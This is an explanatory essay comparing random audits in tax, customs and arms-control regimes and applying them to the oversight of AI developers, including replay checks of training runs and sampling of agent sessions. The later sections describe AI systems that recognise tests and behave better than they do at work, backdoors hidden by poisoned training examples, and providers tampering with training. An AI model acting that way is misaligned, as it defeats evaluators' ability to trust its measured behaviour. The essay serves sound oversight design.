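1. CGU publishes the eligible municipalities in a fixed order.
2. It takes the last four digits of the first and second prizes in the latest federal lottery and joins them into one number, the seed.
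3. It feeds the seed into a named version of a free statistics program, which gives each municipality a random number.
4. In each state, the municipalities with the lowest numbers get an audit, up to the state's quota.

In the order's worked example, winning tickets 10036 and 60858 give the digits 0036 and 0858, which form the seed 360,858. Anyone with a laptop could repeat the draw, while a television viewer in 2003 had to trust that nobody had tampered with the machine. The prototype that the University of Chile built with that country's audit office works the same way but uses a randomness beacon instead of the lottery.

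As in the internet engineers' lottery, removing one name from the list could change many of the results. CGU also narrowed the list before the draw. Its regional offices grouped municipalities into "sectors" along the main travel routes, and the 2016 cycle covered only sectors 1 and 2, so municipalities elsewhere had no chance of an audit in that draw. CGU exempted 74 municipalities because it had audited them recently, and it published their names.

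These restrictions may all have been sensible ways to save on travel and avoid repeat visits. But a citizen who reran the draw and got the same 70 names would have confirmed only that CGU followed its rule for the places it had put on the list. An AI auditor would be imposing similar restrictions if it exempted a developer for six months after each visit, or drew only among companies with offices near its own.

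CGU still audits local governments. Its *Relatório de Gestão 2025* counts audits in 374 municipalities that year, about as many as in the busiest years of the lottery. But a mayor can't use that total to work out the chance of an audit next year.

### The audits of James Comey and Andrew McCabe

Most audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) start because something about a tax return looks wrong. For its National Research Program, the IRS picks returns at random to learn how accurately people report their taxes and where ordinary audits would be most useful. According to Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit Selection Process Flawed but Not Politically Motivated* (2022), these research audits are usually more onerous than traditional ones and often broader. The random selection is meant to serve research rather than deterrence, but two of the audits were suspected of being political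 retribution.

James Comey, whom Donald Trump had dismissed as FBI director, learned in 2019 that the IRS had picked his 2017 tax return for audit. In 2021 the IRS picked the 2019 return of Andrew McCabe, Comey's former deputy, according to CPA Academy's *Former IRS Officials Skeptical of Foul Play in Comey, McCabe Audits*. After The New York Times reported both audits in July 2022, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS's watchdog, reviewed how the returns were drawn.

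The inspector general's report that November largely cleared the IRS and found no evidence of misconduct. It concluded that the IRS had randomly selected the original samples for both years, and that the agency's programs had sorted returns into the right groups and contained no malicious code. Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022) quotes the report's finding that the process worked as designed, which "reduces the ability to select specific taxpayers".

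The inspector general could not confirm one later step. The IRS had drawn more than 10,900 returns for the two years but didn't have the staff to audit them all, so it randomly selected about 4,000 of them. It did not record the seeds for this second selection beforehand, which created a risk that they "could have ensured that specific taxpayers from the original sample remained in the subsamples", according to the report as quoted by Chamberlain Hrdlicka.

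The missing records leave room for suspicion but do little to explain the coincidence. If every return was equally likely to survive the cut, each had about a 37% chance, so a person free to choose the seed would have needed fewer than three tries on average to keep a particular return in. But both returns first had to be among the 10,900, where the inspector general found no sign of tampering, and that was by far the less likely event. Once there, two given returns would both survive an honest cut about 13% of the time.

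The inspector general also found a programming error that dated from 2010. For most returns, the software jumped back to an earlier place in its file of random numbers instead of taking the next one. As a result, it selected some returns that the sampling plan would not have selected. The error went uncorrected for more than a decade and was discovered only because two famous people were selected.

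The IRS replied that manipulation of the second selection was only a theoretical possibility. Eric Toder, a former Treasury official, said in The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits* that nobody could definitively rule it out, but added, "I am 99.99 percent sure that there was no foul play here". That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it is still a judgment about the people involved, and the public waited months for an official with access to confidential files to say even that much. Christian Grose, writing in The Regulatory Review, argues that random audit programmes should put transparency first, for legitimacy and to protect the auditor's reputation.

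The IRS got into difficulty because it drew more audits than it could carry out. The auditor of the six AI developers could face the same problem in an unusually busy week. If the auditor then had to choose which visits to postpone, it could spare a friend even though the draw was honest. It can prevent this by setting a rule in advance that it will visit the developers with the lowest random numbers first and the others the following week.

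### Pakistan's computer ballots

Pakistan's tax authority, the Federal Board of Revenue, selects taxpayers for audit by computer ballot. Under the country's income tax law, the ballot may be "random or parametric". A parametric ballot picks taxpayers who meet certain risk criteria, which the board must by law keep confidential. Tax commissioners have a separate power to start audits themselves.

Each of these powers makes sense, but together they may leave a taxpayer who receives an audit notice unable to tell whether it came from chance, a secret formula or a local official. An AI auditor that combines a minimum rate of random visits with targeted ones could avoid this by disclosing after each visit whether it was random or targeted.

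When the board did run random ballots for its value-added tax, economists could again test what audits achieve. In *Detection Without Deterrence* (2021), Michael Best, Jawad Shah and Mazhar Waseem found that the audits uncovered substantial evasion, but they found no lasting effect on what the audited firms reported or paid.

This is a reason not to rely on the visit itself to reform anyone. It doesn't show that the threat of a random audit is useless, because the comparison was between firms the ballot selected and firms it didn't, and both groups faced that threat. A firm that has just been audited and expects the same risk as before has little new reason to change. It may even have learned that the penalty was bearable.

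### Who gets which inspector?

Customs officers can open only a small share of the containers that pass through a port. Many customs services use software that assigns each import declaration to a colored channel. Green means release without a check, yellow means a check of the documents, and red means a physical search. The software bases the assignment on the importer, the goods and their origin, then moves a small random share of the low-risk declarations into a stricter channel, which works like an audit floor.

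Customs services may also assign declarations to inspectors at random. If importers could choose their inspector, they would choose one they had bribed. Official rules at Madagascar's main port required random assignment. *Corruption in Customs* (2023), by Cyril Chalendard and colleagues, examines whether the port followed those rules.

Researchers counted how often each customs broker, who files declarations for importers, was paired with each inspector. Suppose a broker files 500 declarations at a port with 15 inspectors. Under random assignment, each inspector should get about 33 of them, and a count above 50 would be rare. If one inspector gets 80, someone has almost certainly interfered with the assignment.

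The researchers found such pairs. Declarations that had not been assigned at random had a higher risk of tax evasion than others, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. The loss equaled about 3% of all taxes collected, and a small number of inspectors and brokers accounted for most of it.

The port then handed the assignment of inspectors to a third party. The old pattern of manipulation stopped, which supported the researchers' view that it had been deliberate. But the people involved found a new way to manipulate the process, and the corruption resumed. Separating the draw from the inspections, as California does with its campaign-finance audits, therefore helps only if nobody can alter the result of the draw before the inspections take place.

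In 2015 China's central government told regulators to choose both the companies to inspect and the inspectors at random, and to publish the results promptly. Officials call this policy "double random, one public". Later guidance lets regulators inspect companies with good credit and risk ratings less often, so the draw is random only within groups that officials have defined. Drawing the inspectors at random makes it harder for a company to cultivate a particular official, but outsiders still need a way to confirm that both draws were honest.

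The statistical test from Madagascar would not work for AI developers, because there are far too few visits. Suppose the auditor has eight inspectors, picks one at random for each visit, and visits each of the six developers five times a year. An inspector who visited the same developer three or more times in a year would look suspicious. Yet even if every pick were random, this would happen with at least one developer in about 56% of years.

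The auditor can instead make the choice of inspector checkable. It could apply its verifiable random function to the week, the developer and each available inspector's name, and send the inspector with the lowest result. When it published the proofs a week later, outsiders could check who should have gone. Inspectors would have to declare illness and conflicts of interest before the draw, or the auditor could remove names until it got the one it wanted. If only two of the eight inspectors understand a developer's systems, the auditor might have to draw from a shorter list of specialists.

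### Does publishing the rate weaken it?

An auditor might do better to keep its audit rate secret. People often overestimate the chance of an audit, so announcing the true rate could reassure them. People who don't know the rate may also behave better out of caution.

In 1992, the economists James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee ran a laboratory experiment on how uncertainty affects tax compliance. Participants earned money, decided how much of it to report for tax and faced random audits. In some sessions they knew the audit rate and the other rules, and in others they were uncertain about them. Uncertainty raised compliance when participants got nothing in return for their taxes, but lowered it when the taxes paid for something that benefited the whole group. The experiment therefore gives no general reason to hide the audit rate, and it involved only small sums.

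A much larger experiment in Uruguay, reported in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), raises a different doubt. Marcelo Bergolo and colleagues worked with the national tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters included statistics on how often the authority audited similar firms and what penalties it imposed. The researchers calculated each firm's figures from a different random sample of similar firms, so firms in the same position read different numbers.

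Firms that received the statistics paid about 6% more tax than firms that received a letter without them. But firms that read about a high audit rate did not pay detectably more than firms that read about a low one. In a separate group, the authority told some firms that they had a 25% chance of an audit the following year and others a 50% chance, and again the researchers found no clear difference.

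Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the letters worked by frightening people rather than by helping them calculate their risk. On average, the firms had overestimated that risk, so a firm that calculated should have paid less tax after reading the true figures. If AI developers reacted the same way, it would hardly matter whether the auditor promised an audit rate of 10% or 5%.

There is evidence on the other side. In Denmark, Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) that letters threatening an audit raised the income people declared, and that threatening a certain audit raised it more than threatening a 50% chance of one. In Brazil, mayors knew about the audits long before 2009, but corruption in purchasing still fell when CGU announced a higher audit rate. Zamboni and Litschig can't separate the effect of the higher rate from the effect of receiving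 the letter.

Large AI developers employ lawyers and compliance staff to estimate such risks, so they are likely to be harder to scare than the owner of a small shop and quicker to notice a change in the audit rate. In the running example, a developer that compares average gains and losses will respond to an even chance of a 5% or 15% rate just as it would to a known rate of 10%. Uncertainty alone therefore gains the auditor nothing against such a developer, and secrecy helps only while developers believe the rate is higher than it is.

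With six developers, that belief would not last. If they shared their audit records after a year, they could work out that the rate was probably between 7% and 14%, and a second year would narrow the range. Keeping the rate secret would then add little deterrence, but outsiders, who hear about fewer audits, still couldn't check whether the auditor was maintaining it.

The auditor can also publish only a minimum rate. Publishing "at least 10% a week" commits it to that rate of random audits, while targeted visits keep each developer uncertain how much higher its own chance of an audit is. A published rate can also rise, as the drug-testing rate for truck drivers did in 2020.

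An auditor with too little money for a high audit rate has even more reason to publish its audit rates. Suppose it can afford only 16 audits a year, which gives each of the six developers a 5% chance of an audit each week. At that rate, all six gain by breaking the rules. For the same total cost, the auditor could publicly draw three developers by lot each quarter and promise them a 10% weekly rate. Those three would comply, while the others, knowing they faced no audits, would not. This is still a poor result, but it halves the number of violations. If the auditor kept the three names secret, each of the six would estimate its own risk at 5%, and none would comply.

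## How do nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors use random visits?

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors also choose some of their visits and measurements at random. Unlike tax authorities, they inspect sovereign states, which negotiate beforehand how often inspectors may come and how much warning they must give.

### What nuclear safeguards check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called *safeguards* to verify that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Each country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has at each site, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. Inspectors also look for undeclared production at declared sites, and for other material and activities that the country hasn't declared.

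*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the agency's goals for detecting specific amounts of uranium. For low-enriched uranium, the kind most power reactors use, the agency wants a 50% chance of detecting a diversion within a year if the material contains 75 kg of uranium-235. For highly enriched uranium, which is much closer to weapons material, it wants to detect the production of 25 kg within a month with "high confidence".

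IAEA inspectors often measure a random sample because their resources are limited and they don't want to disrupt the plant, according to the agency's guidance for designers of fuel plants. The agency's standard agreement with states, INFCIRC/153, also caps inspection time. For a plant making low-enriched fuel, the ceiling is 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 days per "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. A plant that handles 500 tonnes a year at 4% enrichment has 800 effective kilograms (500,000 × 0.04²), so its ceiling is 420 inspector-days a year.

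Such a plant normally gets a week's notice of a routine inspection. But under paragraph 84 of the agreement, the agency "may carry out without advance notification a portion of the routine inspections", following "the principle of random sampling". It should still tell the state, where practicable, the general periods when it expects to inspect.

The agency uses this power selectively, alongside a scheduled, usually annual stocktaking. In 1983, operators of plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. By 2006 the agency was making six to ten such visits a year outside its scheduled inspections, according to Boyer and colleagues. At plants that make low-enriched fuel, short-notice random inspections have become the typical way to check deliveries of uranium. In January 2023, inspectors on a surprise visit to Iran's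 Fordow enrichment plant discovered changes that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

### Figures first, inspectors afterwards

A surprise visit achieves less if the operator can correct its records while the inspectors are signing in. In 1984, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed combining random visits with a *mailbox*, such as a tamper-resistant computer. The operator enters its figures in the mailbox every day, before it knows whether anyone will check them. The mailbox serves as a sealed commitment because the operator can't change an entry after learning that inspectors are coming.

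At a fuel plant, the process works as follows:

1. A cylinder of uranium arrives. The operator records its contents in the mailbox, normally on the same day.
2. The operator leaves the cylinder untouched for an agreed number of days. Finished fuel assemblies wait in the same way before they are shipped.
3. Inspectors arrive on a randomly chosen day, read the mailbox and tell the operator which items they have selected.
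4. They count, weigh and scan those items, and send some samples to a laboratory.
5. They use the results to estimate how accurate all the year's entries were, including entries for items that came and went between visits.

The last step works because the operator had to declare every item without knowing whether inspectors would measure it.

In *International Safeguards*, Fishbone considered random visits promising but in need of practical tests. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a test at a Westinghouse fuel plant in 1993. For six months, staff entered their figures in a mailbox every day, and IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced eight times. For most of these visits, the inspectors had just travelled from Canada, where the agency has a regional office.

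During the waiting period, the operator has to store cylinders it would rather use or sell. Boyer and colleagues calculated several combinations of visits and waiting times for a centrifuge plant, each designed to give about a 50% chance of detecting a diversion.

| Random visits a year | Days the operator must keep each cylinder | Days per visit | Inspection days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 5 | 30 |
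| 10 | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| 18 | 11 | 2 | 36 |

The number of visits multiplied by the waiting time is always about 200 days, so the agency can make fewer visits only if the operator keeps its cylinders longer. Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 visits would suit both sides. An AI auditor should be able to make fewer visits, since a developer can easily keep an unaltered copy of a log file for several months.

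A mailbox doesn't help inspectors find a cylinder that the operator never declares. In 2006 the agency was visiting centrifuge plants up to 17 to 21 times a year, yet Boyer and colleagues wrote that it had no way to detect low-enriched uranium made from undeclared material, so *d* in the audit-rate formula was zero for that violation.

They proposed that inspectors compare the cylinders connected to the machinery with the mailbox entries. Cameras would record between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' entry, so the operator couldn't remove a cylinder unseen. In their example, a plant that had understated its capacity by 20% would need about 19 days to make enough undeclared uranium. It would avoid the two-week annual stocktaking, leaving 351 days. With 13 random visits, the chance that at least one falls within those 19 days is 1 − (1 − 19/351)^13, or about 51%.

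### How many items to measure

Suppose a plant has *N* items and has falsified *r* of them. If inspectors measure *n* items at random, the chance that they miss any particular falsified item is 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that they miss all *r* is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. If *b* is the chance of missing them all that the agency is willing to accept, solving for *n* gives the IAEA's standard approximation:

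*n* = *N* × (1 − *b*^(1/*r*))

With 1,000 items, 10 of them falsified and *b* = 5%, the inspectors need to measure about 259 items. The exact answer is 258.

| Falsified items out of 1,000 | Items to measure for a 95% chance of detection | For a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 500 |
| 10 | 259 | 67 |
| 100 | 30 | 7 |

Inspectors don't know how many items the plant has falsified, so the agency calculates *r* from the amount of diverted material it wants to detect. If each item contains 7.5 kg of uranium-235, the plant would have to empty ten to divert 75 kg, so *r* is ten. An AI auditor could similarly set *r* to the number of altered records it would consider a serious violation.

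The plant could instead take a tenth of the material from each of 100 items. Inspectors would then probably pick a falsified item after measuring only a few, but they might not notice that it was slightly short. The agency therefore distinguishes between items that are missing most of their material, some of it or only a little. A handheld radiation detector can reveal an empty container, while small shortages may require laboratory analysis. A sampling plan must specify both how many items inspectors will measure and how accurately.

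A state with several plants can also borrow material from one to cover a shortage at another before inspectors arrive. IAEA guidance lists simultaneous or random inspections as a countermeasure.

### The chemical industry lottery

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants in countries that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many ordinary plants could be adapted to make ingredients for weapons, and there are too many to visit them all every year. In 2015, 4,278 such sites were eligible for inspection and the budget covered 169 inspections, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay, 2015). That is about 4% of sites a year, or one visit per site every 25 years on average.

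For these sites, the convention legally requires random selection. The treaty text published by the OPCW requires its staff to weight the selection by three factors: a fair geographical spread, what the organization knows about each site, and proposals from member states. The treaty left states to agree later on how their proposals would count.

When these inspections began in 2000, OPCW staff randomly picked a country, with equal chances for all, and then a site within it. A country's only plant was therefore 500 times as likely to be picked as any one plant in a country with 500. From 2008 they randomly picked sites directly, taking account of how many sites each country had and how relevant the sites were to the convention.

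In 2011 member states recommended better targeting. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) set out a new method, which gives each site a score:

score = *N*^1.5 × *M* × *G* × *P* × *A*

Here *N* is the number of relevant plants on the site, *M* depends on how much they produce, and *G* depends on the type of product. *P* is 7 if any plant makes certain chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise. *A* is the number of years since the site's last inspection divided by ten if that inspection was in the past ten years, and 1 otherwise. A site with four plants, *M* = 3, *G* = 3 and *P* = 7 that has never had an inspection scores 504, while the simplest uninspected site scores 1.

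Staff sort each country's uninspected sites into three pools by score. Under the 2011 plan, 85% of first inspections come from the top pool, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom. The OPCW described this as a balance between targeting and deterrence. The bottom pool's share works like a low minimum audit rate, since even the lowest-scoring site can be picked.

The method still doesn't take states' proposals into account, because states haven't agreed on how to include them, so the OPCW still called it "interim" in 2023, more than a decade after it took effect. Inspections have gone ahead anyway, which suggests that an auditor can start with a provisional rule while the parties argue about a better one.

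### What states can check

States know the formula, can ask for the list of declared sites and receive a yearly report on the results. Such reports can be useful. OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows that high-scoring sites made up 22% of eligible sites but received 40% of the inspections in the 2022 plan, so the pools did shift inspections toward them. But the score made little difference within the top pool, where low-scoring sites made up 14% of the sites but received 25% of the planned inspections.

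The geographical half of the formula probably explains much of this. It gives a country with *n* sites in a pool 1 + √*n*/2 points, divided equally among those sites. A country with one site gets 1.5 points, while a country with 100 sites gets 6 points, or 0.06 per site. The single site therefore gets 25 times as much weight from geography as each of the 100, however low its score.

States can't check the draw itself so easily. In the procedure Gülay describes, staff run simulations, correct errors and freeze the data. The director-general then runs the selection program and hands the result to the inspection branch. Freezing the data first is sound practice, but this procedure doesn't let a state check the draw afterwards, whereas a verifiable random function would.

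The treaty also caps the number of inspections a state can receive each year at three plus 5% of its declared sites, or at 20 if that is lower, counting both these plants and those that make one class of listed chemicals. A state with 100 sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year. After the eighth, none of its sites can be selected again until January, as would happen under any yearly quota.

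When the draw selects more sites in a state than the limit allows, the OPCW moves the extra inspections elsewhere. For 2022, the correlation between a state's number of eligible sites and its number of inspections was 0.98 in the original draw but 0.89 in the final plan.

Some states also complained about repeat visits to the same plants. In 2019 the OPCW changed its selection method to make a quick return less likely, though still possible. This spreads the burden more fairly, but it also means that operators whose site has just passed an inspection have good reason to expect a long break.

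The state gets at least 120 hours' notice of each visit. A plant would struggle to remove a production line in five days, but it could remove a suspicious drum. An AI developer could restore its logging well before inspectors arrived, so the notice period for chemical inspections would be a poor model for checking AI developers.

### Opening a secret declaration one site at a time

In both systems, the country first provides a list of sites. A country may refuse to do so if it fears an enemy would use the list to choose targets. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that the country seal the full list at the beginning and open it gradually as negotiations progress. Their main example is North Korea.

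A grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, would cover North Korea. For each point, North Korea would seal a message describing the nuclear or missile site there, or stating that there is none. A site's message would give its type, location and status. It would also contain a second sealed message, which North Korea could open later, listing the warheads, missiles and nuclear material at the site. The first message would include a random number from the inspectors, to prove that North Korea didn't prepare the message before receiving the number.

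A computer then hashes the sealed messages in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. North Korea would publish only the final hash, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper. To reveal one site, it would release that site's message and the 18 neighboring hashes needed to recalculate the final one. The other side could then confirm that the site was in the original declaration without learning where any other site was.

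Inspectors would then visit the site and compare it with the message. Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would gain more confidence by picking sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known. Suppose the declaration lists 150 sites, ten of them falsely described. Inspectors who pick 20 at random have a 77% chance of including at least one of the ten, but North Korea could leave out all ten if it picked the 20 itself.

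Random picks from the list would not reveal a site that North Korea had left off it. If the United States suspected a particular place, it could ask North Korea to open the message for that grid point. If North Korea had declared a site there, the two sides could plan an inspection. If it had declared that nothing was there, a special inspection would have to check whether that was true. North Korea would risk being caught in a lie it could no longer correct, but only at a place someone already suspected.

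*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses sealed commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track individual warheads without revealing sensitive details. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) considers a state that limits its missiles without a treaty partner. In the case study published by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, the state seals a declaration about its missile silos and uses public random numbers to select which ones to show. Satellites can then photograph the empty silos. This is close to a checkable random draw for audits, except that the state being checked runs the draw.

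### Ceilings instead of floors

An AI auditor that promises a 10% audit rate guarantees a minimum, whereas the nuclear and chemical agreements set maximums because the states that negotiated them would be inspected themselves. If the six developers helped write the rules for their own audits, they would probably ask for maximums too.

Setting a fixed number of inspections each year has helped the OPCW keep to its plans. Its member states approve the number of industry inspections in the budget, and OPCW (2025) reported that inspectors completed all 200 planned for 2024. But states can approve a smaller number the following year.

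| Type of site | Inspections budgeted for 2015 | Inspections completed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The two most closely controlled groups of chemicals | 53 | 53 |
| A third, less closely controlled group | 19 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 169 | 137 |

The cuts fell entirely on the last two groups, whose sites the treaty requires the OPCW to select at random, and which together lost 22% of their inspections. Concentrating on the more dangerous chemicals may have been sensible, but the cuts show that an inspectorate can carry out every inspection it budgeted for while the chance of a random visit falls.

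The convention also lets a state demand an inspection of a site it suspects, but no state did so in 2024. Demanding one means publicly accusing another government. Inspectors can more easily continue random visits year after year because these involve no accusation.

The nuclear system's declared inventories are harder to adapt to AI than its mailbox declarations. When someone removes uranium from a plant, inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what is left. But a developer can copy a model without changing the original, so an auditor could examine every declared model and find nothing missing. An auditor can, however, check a mailbox entry about a training run against other records from the same day.

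A sampling plan works only if inspectors can enter the selected sites. IAEA (2025) reported that by September 3, 2025, Iran had sent no accounting reports on its safeguarded nuclear facilities since the military attacks on them that year. The agency had carried out two inspections at the Bushehr power plant in late August but had lost access to the other facilities. It warned that the longer it went without checking Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could no longer give assurances about it. A proof that the random draw had selected a particular plant would have documented each missed visit but would not have given inspectors access.

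## How would random checks of AI training and use work?

AI developers' computers can record almost everything they do, so an auditor can check a random sample of the records without visiting anyone. Several recent designs follow the same order:

1. The developer records its work and publishes a hash that seals the records.
2. A public random number, which didn't exist when the developer sealed the records, selects some of them.
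3. The developer opens the selected records, and the auditor checks them.

This is the nuclear inspectors' mailbox with computer files in place of uranium cylinders.

The third step differs between training and use. An auditor can recompute a piece of a training run and check whether the numbers match. But when an AI agent has been answering someone's email, there is no correct result to recompute, so somebody has to judge whether it behaved acceptably.

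### Replaying part of a training run

A training run consists of many small steps. In each one, the computer takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's predictions are (the *loss*) and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *weights*) to reduce the loss. Another computer with the same starting point, batch and settings can repeat the step.

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this to fine-tuning, where a client pays a provider to train an existing model further on the client's data. The provider might skip steps to save money or tamper with the model.

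Before training, the provider and the auditor fix the settings, the dataset and the rule for choosing which steps to check. At each step, the provider seals a record with hashes of the complete training state before and after, the batch, the loss, the size of the update and a link to the previous record. Every few steps it also saves a full copy of the training state, called a *checkpoint*. When the run ends, the provider publishes a hash that covers all the records. The next number from the drand network then selects the steps to check. For each one, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays the steps from there and checks that the results match the sealed records bit for bit.

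Suspicious training steps are more likely to be drawn for checking. A program ranks the steps by how unusual their reported losses and updates look. Eight of every ten draws come from the most unusual 15%, and the other two come from the remaining steps.

In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, the researchers planted three violations in a run of 100 steps: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The draw selected ten steps. The auditor's program accepted the first seven, rejected step 35 and stopped. Training took about six minutes and the audit took nearly two and a half. The program also rejected the other two violations when the researchers ran it on those steps. But the draw had not selected step 19 or any step near it, so a provider whose only violation was the false loss would have passed. The prototype generated its random numbers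 locally instead of using drand, so it tested the replay but not the public draw.

Ranking the steps made audits faster for some violations and slower for others. On a smaller model, the researchers calculated how many steps an auditor would need to sample for a 90% chance of picking an altered one. If the provider had quadrupled the learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights) at five steps, ranking cut the sample from 37 steps to 12 and the audit time by 49%. With ten such steps, it cut the time by 67%. But skipped updates didn't stand out, so the targeted draws were wasted and the audit took 38% longer than a uniform one.

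The researchers could choose these sample sizes only because they knew where the violations were. The ranking also relies on figures the provider reports about itself. When the researchers replaced the figures at the altered steps with unremarkable ones, none of those steps ranked among the most unusual. An auditor that has promised a minimum rate should therefore count only the uniform draws toward that rate.

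A successful replay shows that the selected steps followed the declared procedure. It doesn't verify the unchecked steps, and it wouldn't reveal harmful examples in a dataset that both sides had approved.

Exact replay also makes it easier to check the auditor. The auditor's overseer could ask for a number that appears only in the middle of the calculation, and a second auditor could confirm it exactly, which is not possible with an inspector's impression of a site visit.

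### What 300 samples can find

Suppose a developer has sealed 10,000 steps and altered 100 of them, and the auditor samples 300 uniformly at random. Each sampled step has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 300 are unaltered is about 0.99^300, or 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered step. If the developer altered only ten steps, that chance falls to 26%, and if it altered only one, to 3%.

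Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that a random check could miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, because a few training examples can be enough to plant one. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers, and they published a hash for every step. Volunteers could divide the steps among themselves and check the whole run, although nobody has promised to. Training this way cost about five times as much as usual.

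Most of the extra computing time goes to preventing rounding differences. Computers round almost every result, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so the auditor's result can differ from an honest provider's in the last digits. ReplayAudit avoids this by requiring the auditor to use the same type of chip and software as the provider, and both to calculate in a fixed order. This made training models with 7 billion weights 13% to 50% slower. Sealing the records added less than 1%.

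*OVIG* instead accepts small differences. The provider saves and seals the training state only at the ends of long intervals. A random draw then selects intervals for a committee to replay on its own chips. At the end of each replayed interval, the committee compares *gradients*, which give the direction and size of the change training would make to each weight. To set the tolerance, the researchers measured how far honest replays differed on ten types of chip and multiplied the result by three.

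In tests on language and image models, this check caught every provider that dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, calculated with less precision than agreed, or altered the training examples. The researchers also simulated a provider that knew the tolerance and used all of it to push a language model toward chosen wrong answers. This attack succeeded 86% of the time without the check and never with it. Honest work occasionally failed the check. The highest failure rate was 1.1% of intervals, when the researchers reused a tolerance set on a different dataset.

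These detection rates apply only to the intervals the committee opens. In the paper's overhead example, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals and the committee opens 25 of them, which adds 14.3% to the computation required. If the provider altered 100 steps in 100 different intervals, the committee would have a 99.7% chance of opening at least one of them. If all 100 altered steps were in the same interval, the chance of opening it would be 5%.

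A lower audit rate requires a larger penalty here too. In the same example, the provider pays a deposit that it loses if it fails an audit. The deposit has to be about $493 if the committee opens 5% of intervals and $2,436 if it opens 1%. Opening 5% adds only about $5 in committee work, so the higher rate seems well worth the extra cost.

Saving fewer checkpoints also reduces storage. In this example, OVIG's long intervals cut it from roughly 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. *SciCheck* (2026) saves space by making the random draw during training. After each pass through the data, the developer seals its checkpoints, keeps those selected by the draw and deletes the rest. But an auditor who becomes suspicious later can't replay the parts of training whose checkpoints were deleted.

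### Sampling an AI system's real work

To find out how an AI system behaves in use, an auditor could give it test tasks. But a system that recognizes a test may behave better than it does at work. deVadoss proposed in October 2026 that auditors sample real tasks instead:

1. The auditor picks a random sample of upcoming tasks, such as 400 of the next 40,000, and publishes a sealed commitment to the list before the first task arrives.
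2. The system does all its work as usual.
3. Independent judges decide which of the 400 tasks it failed.
4. The auditor opens the list, so everyone can confirm that it didn't swap tasks after seeing the results.

deVadoss proves that the sample is unbiased, meaning that the failure rate in the sample equals, on average, the failure rate across all the work. Whether a task is on the list is unrelated to anything the system can observe, so the system can't treat the listed tasks differently. The proof holds only if the sample stays hidden from the audited system until it has acted.

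Suppose the rules allow a 5% failure rate and the system's true failure rate is 6%. The auditor certifies the system if it fails at most 11 of 400 tasks. On a sealed sample, it would fail about 24 tasks on average and have a 0.2% chance of being certified. If the auditor instead used separate test tasks, and the system recognized all of them and cut its failures by 60%, it would fail about ten and have a 74% chance. If it recognized only half of them, its chance would still be 8.7%.

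All of deVadoss's evidence comes from calculations and simulations with invented failure rates, not from tests of real AI systems. The figures show how misleading a test could be if a system behaved this way, but not how often systems do.

The judges need to be independent because a developer that controls them can call every failure a success, which makes even the most careful sampling useless. deVadoss calls this an institutional requirement that statistics can't replace. Auditors can also use the sample to assess whoever certified the system earlier. If an evaluator put the failure rate at 2% and the sealed sample shows 6%, the evaluator needs to explain the difference.

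As with a sealed audit schedule, a public random number should help determine the list. If the developer keeps full records of every task, it is easier to seal each day's records at midnight and use the next beacon number to choose which to open. Then there is no list to keep secret while the system is working.

### A promise to review 1% of agent sessions

Suppose a lab promises to review a random 1% of its agent sessions and draws them this way each night. The chance that reviewers see a particular behavior at least once depends on how many sessions contain it.

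| Sessions with the behavior | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

A 1% sample is good for estimating how common a behavior is. With a million sessions a month, the laboratory would review 10,000. If 20 of them contained a violation, it would estimate a rate of 0.2%, and the true rate would probably be between 0.12% and 0.31%. But a problem in a small part of the work may barely change the average. deVadoss gives the example of a system that fails 2% of its tasks overall but 15% in a category that makes up 1% of its work. An ordinary audit of 400 tasks would certify the system 85% of the time. Checking that category properly would take a total sample of about 31,200 tasks.

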